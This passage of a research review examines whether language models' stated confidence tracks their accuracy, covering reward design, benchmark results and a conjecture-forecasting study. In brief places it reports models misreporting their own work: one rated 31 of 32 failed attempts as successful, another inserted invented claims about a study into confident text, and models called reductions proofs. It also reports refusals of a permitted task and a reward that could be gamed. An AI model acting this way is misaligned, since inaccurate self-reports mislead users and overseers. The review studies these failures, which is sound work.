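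They also argue informally that perfect self-knowledge is impossible. If a system has n bits of storage and uses m of them for knowledge, a full description of its limits has to fit in the other n − m bits, yet it must cover all n. This argument works only if the description cannot be compressed. A short rule such as "unreliable on anything after 2024" covers many gaps in a few words, so finite storage alone does not rule out good self-knowledge. The lack of access to the truth is a more serious obstacle, but it applies only to errors that leave no trace in the model. Cheang and colleagues found weak traces even for errors that draw on real associations.

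For warnings on a new subject, the most important comparison is between trained confidence and output consistency. Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can compute consistency on a multiple-choice question without any training. If consistency predicts accuracy on new topics nearly as well as trained confidence does, training adds little there. Training adds more on subjects close to the training questions, so a hospital, for example, could collect checked questions from its own departments to train on.

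### Why rewards make models overconfident

The training in this study was aimed at confidence. Most training is aimed at the answers, and its effect on calibration depends on what it optimises. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) minimise the average of −log(probability), which here is

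−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, where the probability matches the frequency. Reinforcement learning instead has the model produce answers and rewards the good ones. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1, so the model gets the most reward by always answering A. Its token probability rises to 100% while its accuracy on these questions stays at 70%. When people's preferences determine the reward, overconfidence has a further cause. The software that scores answers in their place often gives higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is right, according to research cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

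Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, made the same theoretical argument and tested it on Qwen3 4B. They trained copies of the model on identical data from seven benchmarks, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning) or DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers). For classification, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)).

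| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The released model was overconfident. The researchers sorted its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, the average confidence rounded to 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, the group with 75% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.755.

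The results are stronger evidence for the paper's claim that supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration than for its claim that GRPO and DPO damage it. Calibration error fell after both GRPO and DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming more accurate while their confidence stayed near 100%, which narrowed the gap between the two. Qwen3 had also been trained with GRPO before its release, so the experiment did not start from an undamaged model.

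Other evidence of damage is mixed. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO made models about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, but left most of their confidence values near 1, as in the base model. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that discrimination got steadily worse during GRPO while accuracy improved. This is more troubling because relabelling the confidence levels can't restore a lost ranking.

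Xie and colleagues found a practical benefit of better calibration when they let the model look up documents only if its confidence in an answer to a TriviaQA question was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them. The released model could not be adjusted in this way, because it searched for between 25% and 31% of questions at almost any threshold. But Xie and colleagues tested on the same seven benchmarks that supplied the training data. Given what Yax and colleagues found, an ECE of 0.034 on those benchmarks is weak evidence that the model would be well calibrated on other subjects.

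### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Reinforcement learning can also reward good confidence estimates. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason step by step, give an answer and then state a confidence q. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is c, the average reward is highest at q = c, where it equals c − c(1 − c) = c². Since c² rises with c, the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. For a guess with a 50% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.25 if the model states 50% and 0 if it states 100%. The threshold scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues has a similar aim, but the model only has to decide whether to answer or abstain.

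Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that stated 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would again do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

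Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them so that the amount of missing evidence varied. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, including some on science, school mathematics and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
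| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The scores in the middle row are what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. With 63% of answers right, that gives an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The reward for correctness lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose so much. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

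The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets the error was seven times as large, at 0.21, though still about half that of the base model. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain often remains high in absolute terms. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

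Discrimination carried over much better, at 0.68 compared with 0.69. The model still ranked its answers about equally well on new datasets but gave them the wrong confidence scores, which relabelling can correct. When the training questions came from mathematics, however, AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

Damani and colleagues also tried a linear probe on the hidden states of the model trained for correctness only. Its ECE was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 elsewhere, so its confidence, too, was accurate mainly near its training data. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports this by comparing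 reward schemes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and rewards with a Brier term produced good calibration.

These averages don't show whether the Brier reward helps with confident errors. A model could reach an AUROC of 0.68 by stating less confidence when its answers vary between attempts, while staying confident on questions it always gets wrong. Testing this would require comparing a model's stated confidence on questions it reliably gets wrong with its confidence on questions it reliably gets right.

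### Larger models and longer answers

Yax and colleagues chose models that fit on a single graphics processor and stored each parameter in 4 bits. They report sizes of 3 to 9 billion parameters, although one of them, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion. A larger model might encode subtler signs of error, or it might just be more accurate, which would make consistency a better proxy and confident errors rarer.

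Multiple-choice questions also make consistency unusually easy to compute, since the model divides its probability among a few fixed options and nobody has to group answers by meaning. The study used questions that models answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. A model that reliably gets a question wrong when it answers directly may get it right after reasoning through several steps.

Reasoning also makes the token probabilities less informative. Damani and colleagues found that a model usually settles on its answer while reasoning, so the tokens in its written answer have a high probability whether or not the answer is right. On HotpotQA, confidence based on these probabilities had an ECE of 0.36. To measure a reasoning model's output consistency, researchers would have to compare its answers across many separate attempts, and the confidence the model learned might follow that kind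 of consistency less closely.

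## How current models' stated confidence compares with their accuracy

People who use a commercial model usually can't see its hidden states or token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models for a confidence figure with every answer in a task similar to a junior financial analyst's work.

### Six models in a data room

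A data room is a folder of documents that people study before an investment or a takeover. Sánchez wrote an artificial one about finance and insurance, which made every fact traceable to its source, and tested the models on 41 questions. A typical question is whether a fund may buy more of something it already holds. The answer depends on the version of the fund's rules in force that day, the limit those rules set on the size of a holding, and the fund's current value, which appears in a separate monthly report.

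The models could search the folder and run programs. In the clean condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the buried condition, it held the whole collection, including irrelevant material. Each model tried every question three times in each condition and had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used.

The table shows each model's overall accuracy, then its average confidence and accuracy on answers where it stated a confidence of 90 or above. The last column is the AUROC in the buried condition, calculated from Sánchez's counts for four confidence bands, with answers in the same band treated as ties.

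| Model | Accuracy: clean, buried | At 90 or above, clean: stated, right | At 90 or above, buried: stated, right | AUROC, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83%, 79% | 98.5%, 82.9% | 98.4%, 81.4% | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89%, 78% | 94.5%, 94.8% | 93.5%, 88.9% | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89%, 80% | 94.8%, 92.9% | 93.1%, 91.8% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87%, 74% | 94.4%, 95.2% | 94.0%, 93.4% | 0.85 |
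| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85%, 67% | 99.9%, 85.2% | 99.0%, 79.6% | 0.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 83%, 74% | 97.6%, 85.6% | 97.4%, 78.2% | 0.60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In the clean condition, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one. Its calibration was worse just below the top confidence band. In the clean condition, only 13 of the 20 answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right.

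In Sánchez's buried condition, Qwen3.8-Max was the best at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. It made more errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, 32 against 26, but it gave only 5 of them a confidence of 90 or above, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22. Someone who checked every answer below 90 would read 47 of Qwen3.8-Max's 123 answers and miss 5 errors, but would read only 5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and miss 22 errors.

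### Wrong answers stated at 80% or more

In the buried condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers that included a numerical confidence. The stated confidence was 80 or more for 120 of these (72%) and below 50 for only 15. No model declined to answer, but the scoring gave no credit for declining.

The 72% is the share of errors that were confident, but a user looking at a confident answer needs to know how often confident answers are wrong. By the same counts, 120 of the 659 confident answers (18%) were wrong, compared with 23% of all answers that came with a confidence score. Confident answers were therefore only slightly less likely to be wrong. Low confidence was much more informative, since only one of the 25 answers with a score below 60 was right.

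The grading makes these figures less reliable. An automatic grader accepted an answer if it contained the text in the answer key, or a number close enough to it, so it could reject a correct answer written differently, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Like the gaps in Simhi and colleagues' answer key, these mistakes probably inflate the number of confident errors. When an automated review provisionally regraded the answers, the share of errors stated with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%.

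Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions conflicted with their own source documents. For a third question, the answer key required a detail that the question did not ask for, and only three of the six models happened to include it. Sánchez therefore declines to rank the models, and the differences between them in the table warrant the same caution. The sampling error on a model's accuracy in one condition is about 7 or 8 percentage points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap is well outside that range, but Fable 5's 5-point gap in the buried condition is within it.

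### Fifteen models and one person

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models and one human volunteer the same 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Others ask for exact arithmetic or for a particular word in a famous book. The last group asks for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

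The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. The models answered every question three times, and their prompt defined 100 as certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The table shows the volunteer and five of the models. Its third column gives the Brier score each would have got by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy | ECE |
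|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, although the two models' scores were the same to three decimal places. Both scores were better than the volunteer's by 0.002. That difference is smaller than the standard deviations between the models' own runs, which were 0.012 and 0.006, so the test doesn't show that either model is better than this person or people in general.

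The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as well-judged confidence, and the third column helps to separate the two. By varying their confidence from question to question, the volunteer cut their score by about half, from 0.208 to 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 cut its score by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28%. The volunteer was therefore better at judging which answers to doubt, but the models offset this by being right more often. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE.

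ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models did worse than a calibrated guesser, who is right 25% of the time, always states 25% and scores 0.1875. This comparison is harsher than it sounds. The guesser scores well because answers that are usually wrong are easier to predict than answers that are right about half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its score of 0.191 is better than the 0.220 it would have got by always stating its own accuracy, so its confidence did carry information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating a constant. It mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%, and its confidence had little relation to whether it was right.

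### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% while accuracy averaged 79%. Like people, the models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 59%, but nearly all were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension.

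These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. A question might say that a man has reached the age of 80, then ask for his age at death and the probability that this guess is within five years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from United States life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

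P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over all ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age i, given their current age, and qᵢ is the probability of dying at that age. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing its subject. The method also avoids faulty answer keys.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the chance of being right was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. If confidence rises linearly with the true probability between these two points, the two are equal at about 66%, and the models are overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

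Michael and colleagues explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. If a model's confidence responds only partly to difficulty, its accuracy falls faster than its confidence as questions get harder, even without a general tendency to overrate itself. The five models that reason step by step before answering had much less of this problem. Their confidence on LifeEval averaged 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

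In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a computer task before starting it, based only on its description. The tasks included configuring a system and repairing code with typed commands. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, so that its forecast could be compared with its success rate.

| Model | Success, easier tasks | Forecast too high by | Success, harder tasks | Forecast too high by |
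|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is a large model, and the other two have about 9 billion parameters. All three lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

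Qwen3.5-9B was no better at judging some of its finished work. On another task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, although only one had passed. Because the comparison included only one large model, the study can't show how much of the difference is due to size.

### When the answer appears to be the model's own

A model's confidence in the same answer can change depending on who seems to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The researchers presented one of the options as either the model's earlier reply or part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

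Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it did not. The difference was 18 percentage points when the model stated a percentage, 27 points when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and 16 points when the researchers took confidence from token probabilities. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences ranged from 8 to 22 points.

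Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The measured total ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so in most cases the model would not have chosen the answer attributed to it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of labelling an answer as the model's or the user's. Labelling it as the user's also improved calibration, but three quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration on these questions. The improvement on school mathematics and on questions without options is better evidence that the method is useful.

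This result may be surprising, since models often agree with their users too readily. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

### Confidence that did not track correctness

In one recent test, models' confidence was almost useless for judging whether an individual answer was correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old wished for season tickets to ice hockey games.

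The accuracy and confidence figures come from the version of the test with no background information. The correlations between confidence and correctness also include three versions with added context.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
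| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Random matching would give an accuracy of 33%. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and its confidence accounted for just 1% to 2% of the variation in correctness. Three models were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, but its confidence scores did not help identify its errors.

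In most versions, Lee revealed the right answers after each session and asked the model for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, but it had the lowest accuracy. Explaining an error well afterwards seems to be poor evidence that a model could have avoided it.

Lee calls the work a case study. The models made thousands of judgements, but only about three texts, which Lee presents as examples that run against stereotypes about age. A model that associates formal writing with adults will make the same confident mistake every time. The significance tests for the correlations also treat repeated judgements of one text as independent. Lee did not test human readers, who might well have made the same mistakes.

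### Declining to answer

GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the writers in 15 of Lee's sessions, sometimes on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. If a test allows refusals, researchers can count them as expressed doubt.

*AA-Omniscience*, which is run by the outside tester Artificial Analysis rather than the models' developers, tests models with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its index penalises wrong answers and rewards a model for abstaining when unsure. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The leading scores in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in another edition with 44, but the two editions are not directly comparable.

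Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in version 1.1, at 68%. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits its range and zero point, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, so it gave a wrong answer about twice as often as it abstained. Such scoring corresponds to the 50% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so a user who can tolerate fewer errors would want the model to abstain more often.

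### Why the studies disagree

Three of the models appear in both Sánchez's and Lee's studies, and Sánchez also gave them an easy test of reading values from charts. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, over all answers that came with a numerical confidence.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | +1 | −8 | +14 |
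| Data room, clean | +16 | +2 | +15 |
| Data room, buried | +19 | +8 | +21 |
| Matching writers to texts | +1 | −27 | +10 |

Task difficulty explains much of the variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% on the charts and in both versions of the data room, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 83% and then 79%. It looks well calibrated on the charts only because its accuracy there happened to be close to the confidence it nearly always states. Difficulty does not explain the last row, where its stated confidence fell to 64%. The model may have treated guessing a stranger's age as uncertain from the start.

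A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. DeepSeek V4 expressed much more doubt about the same texts when Lee asked for a probability for each of the three possible writers than when Lee asked for a single confidence figure. The single figure averaged 88%. Splitting the other 12% equally between the two remaining writers gives an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.65 bits, the highest value consistent with 88%. When the model gave a probability for every writer, the entropy averaged 1.11 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three equally likely writers. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for each option in their multiple-choice tests, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked only about the chosen one.

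A list of options can make a question much easier. When Lee removed the three labels and asked for the writers' ages, Claude Fable 5's accuracy on the 17-year-old's text fell from 92% to 26%, even though estimates within three years counted as correct. Three other models never guessed within three years. The models had no options to choose from in the data room, as in most ordinary use, so results from multiple-choice tests may be too favourable.

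These studies use small samples of questions. Repeating 41 questions three times shows how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't add new questions. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions, 50 of each type, and Lee uses three texts. Differences of a few points between models in any of these studies could easily disappear with another set of questions.

### What "95% sure" tells a user

In the buried data room, the six models gave 564 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Their confidence averaged 96%, but the grader accepted 85% of the answers. In the clean condition, it accepted 89%. For similar work, the odds that a "95% sure" answer is right are therefore closer to six or eight to one than to the literal nineteen to one. The true odds may be somewhat better, since the grader rejected some correct answers. They may also vary with difficulty, exceeding nineteen to one on easy questions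 and falling much lower on hard ones.

Users can replace this rough figure with one they measure by checking the model's answers themselves. If 85 out of 100 answers given with about 95% confidence turn out to be right, the next answer given with 95% confidence has about an 85% chance of being right, give or take 7 points, as long as the model, the kind of question and the way of asking stay the same.

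Presenting the answer as the user's and asking the model again for its probability may also help. This should reduce the model's bias towards its own answers, though the probability may still be too high. A second model can provide another check, but its errors may overlap with the first one's. Of the questions that at least one of Sánchez's six models got wrong, 47% were missed by most of the models under the original grading, and 14% after the provisional regrading.

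A single confidence percentage is least useful for a long reply. While Sánchez was preparing the paper, Claude Fable 5 supplied accurate tables of results along with three invented claims about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and found the errors by checking the source documents. This one incident doesn't show how often such errors occur, but an overall "95%" on that reply would not have shown which parts to check. Even if each of 20 independent claims has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 36%.

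## One hundred open conjectures: a model forecasts its own success

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed but nobody has proved or disproved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had a leading model choose 100 conjectures, forecast its chance of settling each one, and then try. The tests of stated confidence described so far used questions with known answers, but these conjectures were meant to be unsolved.

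The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which divides its work among parallel subagents. In July 2026 it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The proof took 64 subagents just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who found the proof surprisingly short. A high forecast for an open conjecture was therefore not absurd in itself.

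### How 100 conjectures became 87

On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as soap films. The researchers, some of whom work in that field, had asked for problems that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. To keep it from choosing only easy problems, they asked for 50 lesser-known ones and 50 that specialists would recognise. The model estimated its chance of resolving each problem, with every estimate between 50% and 99%.

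Until 1 September, copies of the model worked on all 100 problems. They could search the literature, run calculations and save their work. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate copy had checked it, and every accepted solution also has a version that a computer can verify.

| | Problems | Solved by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 100 | 13 |
| Without 8 that already had solutions | 92 | 11 |
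| Without 2 that the researchers had stated incorrectly | 90 | 9 |
| Without 3 that had no clear true-or-false form | 87 | 9 |

The model had solved two of the first eight while compiling the list, and other people had published solutions to the other six. Its list wrongly described five of the eight as open. Other people solved three of the final 87 after the forecasts. These three count as failures because the model did not solve them. The remaining 75 are still open.

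The exclusions hardly affect the results. The Brier score is 0.351 for the 87 problems and 0.346 for all 100, and the AUROC is 0.714 for the 87 and 0.709 for all 100.

### A useful ranking with poor probabilities

For each band, the table shows how many solutions the model found and how many the forecasts implied, which is the number of problems times the average forecast.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solutions implied | Solutions found | Share solved |
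|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 11.8 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12.3 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 6.6 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 53.7 | 9 | 10.3% |

The model forecast about 54 solutions and found 9. With so few successes, the true success rate is uncertain, but its 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% is far below the average forecast of 61.7%. The forecasts were too high in every band, so the expected calibration error equals the overall gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate, 0.513.

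A constant forecast of 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than the model's 0.351. A constant forecast of 10% would have given 0.093, although nobody knew beforehand which constant to use.

The forecasts did better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714 against the 0.5 expected by chance. The model solved 4 (23.5%) of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, but only 5 (7.1%) of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would expect about 1.8 solutions from a random choice. Choosing the 17 with the highest forecasts would give her 4, but she would miss the 5 solutions among the rest.

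Replacing each forecast with the share of problems solved in its band would keep this benefit, remove most of the miscalibration, and lower the Brier score to 0.083. That is only about a tenth below the 0.093 for a constant forecast, even though the new forecasts are calculated from the same results used to score them. So the ranking adds only a little information about individual problems.

The evidence for the ranking is also much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine solutions represent about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled 92 problems, keeping related ones together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5. Even if all 87 problems were independent, a random choice of 17 would include at least four of the nine solved ones about 7% of the time.

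Results on programming tasks provide some support for the general pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks. All the models overestimated their success, but most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would.

### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from another statement, usually a simpler one. This can be progress, but the conjecture stays open until someone proves the other statement.

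The highest forecast among the 87 problems, 90%, was for a conjecture about the index of the Carlotto–Schulz hypertorus. This shape is a minimal hypersurface, a higher-dimensional relative of a soap film, and slight deformations leave its area almost unchanged. Some of them still reduce the area slightly, and the index is the number of independent ways to do this. The model reduced the problem to inequalities about the solutions of differential equations, but it could not prove that the inequalities held uniformly across a whole range of cases.

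The model forecast an 85% chance of success on another conjecture, which stated that a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid has an index of four. It showed that this depends on whether two explicit quantities have the right sign, but did not establish the signs. On other problems, numerical calculations gave the right sign by a comfortable margin, but the margin shrank to zero as the parameters approached extreme values.

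A forecast should include the chance of completing the last step. If a reduction has a 90% chance of working and the remaining inequality has a 10% chance of being provable, the chance of a full solution is 9%. A model that forecasts near 90% is treating the inequality as almost certain to be provable. One could test this explanation by having the model list every unproved step and its probability before it gives the overall forecast.

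### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

The researchers used Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. According to Lean's manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or declare a convenient new axiom, but both show up when a user runs the command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. The proofs in the study contain no "sorry" and use only Lean's three standard axioms.

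Lean comes closer to infallibility than any language model, but only in checking whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Even then, users have to trust the logic, the kernel and the computer that runs it. They also have to decide for themselves whether the formal statement means what they intended.

Some of the study's guarantees are conditional. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, lacks much of the theory that geometric analysts use, so the researchers entered some known results as assumptions. The kernel then confirms that the conjecture holds if those results do. The paper's abstract mentions such assumptions for "a couple of questions", but its appendix describes them for eight of the nine solutions.

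The cleanest certificates include those for the two problems that the researchers had stated incorrectly. One of these concerns a function f(x, y) and a parameter a. Let D be the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives of f, and let w = Dᵃ. The researchers' version stated that if w satisfies a certain equation and a lies outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3, then f must be quadratic, provided that it meets some further conditions. This version allowed a = 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so w is then constant, and the equation, which involves only the second derivatives of w, holds automatically. The model therefore only needed a suitable function that isn't quadratic, and gave

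f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴

Here D = 1 + 12x², which is always positive. The example refutes the statement as written, but the mathematicians who proposed it were asking about nonzero a.

The other problem concerns generalised surfaces made of weighted sheets. The original conjecture requires whole-number weights, but the researchers' version omitted this requirement. The model stacked infinitely many planes ever closer to a base plane, with rapidly shrinking weights. The plane at height 1/4 has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. Lean accepted both answers without assuming any geometry, but Khaitan and colleagues counted both as failures to solve the intended problem.

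### Formal statements that miss the intended meaning

A small change can make a formal statement much easier to prove. Consider the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. That is, there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x). Swapping the order of "there is an x" and "for every y" gives "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivial because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of either. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of the formal statements produced by a leading translation system differed in meaning from the originals.

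Khaitan and colleagues looked for such differences by having one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. This exposed two omissions in an earlier draft, which they corrected. In the final version, all 13 Lean files passed as faithful, including the two for the incorrectly stated problems. This check is little help when the source itself lacks a condition, because a Lean statement can match the source and still be wrong.

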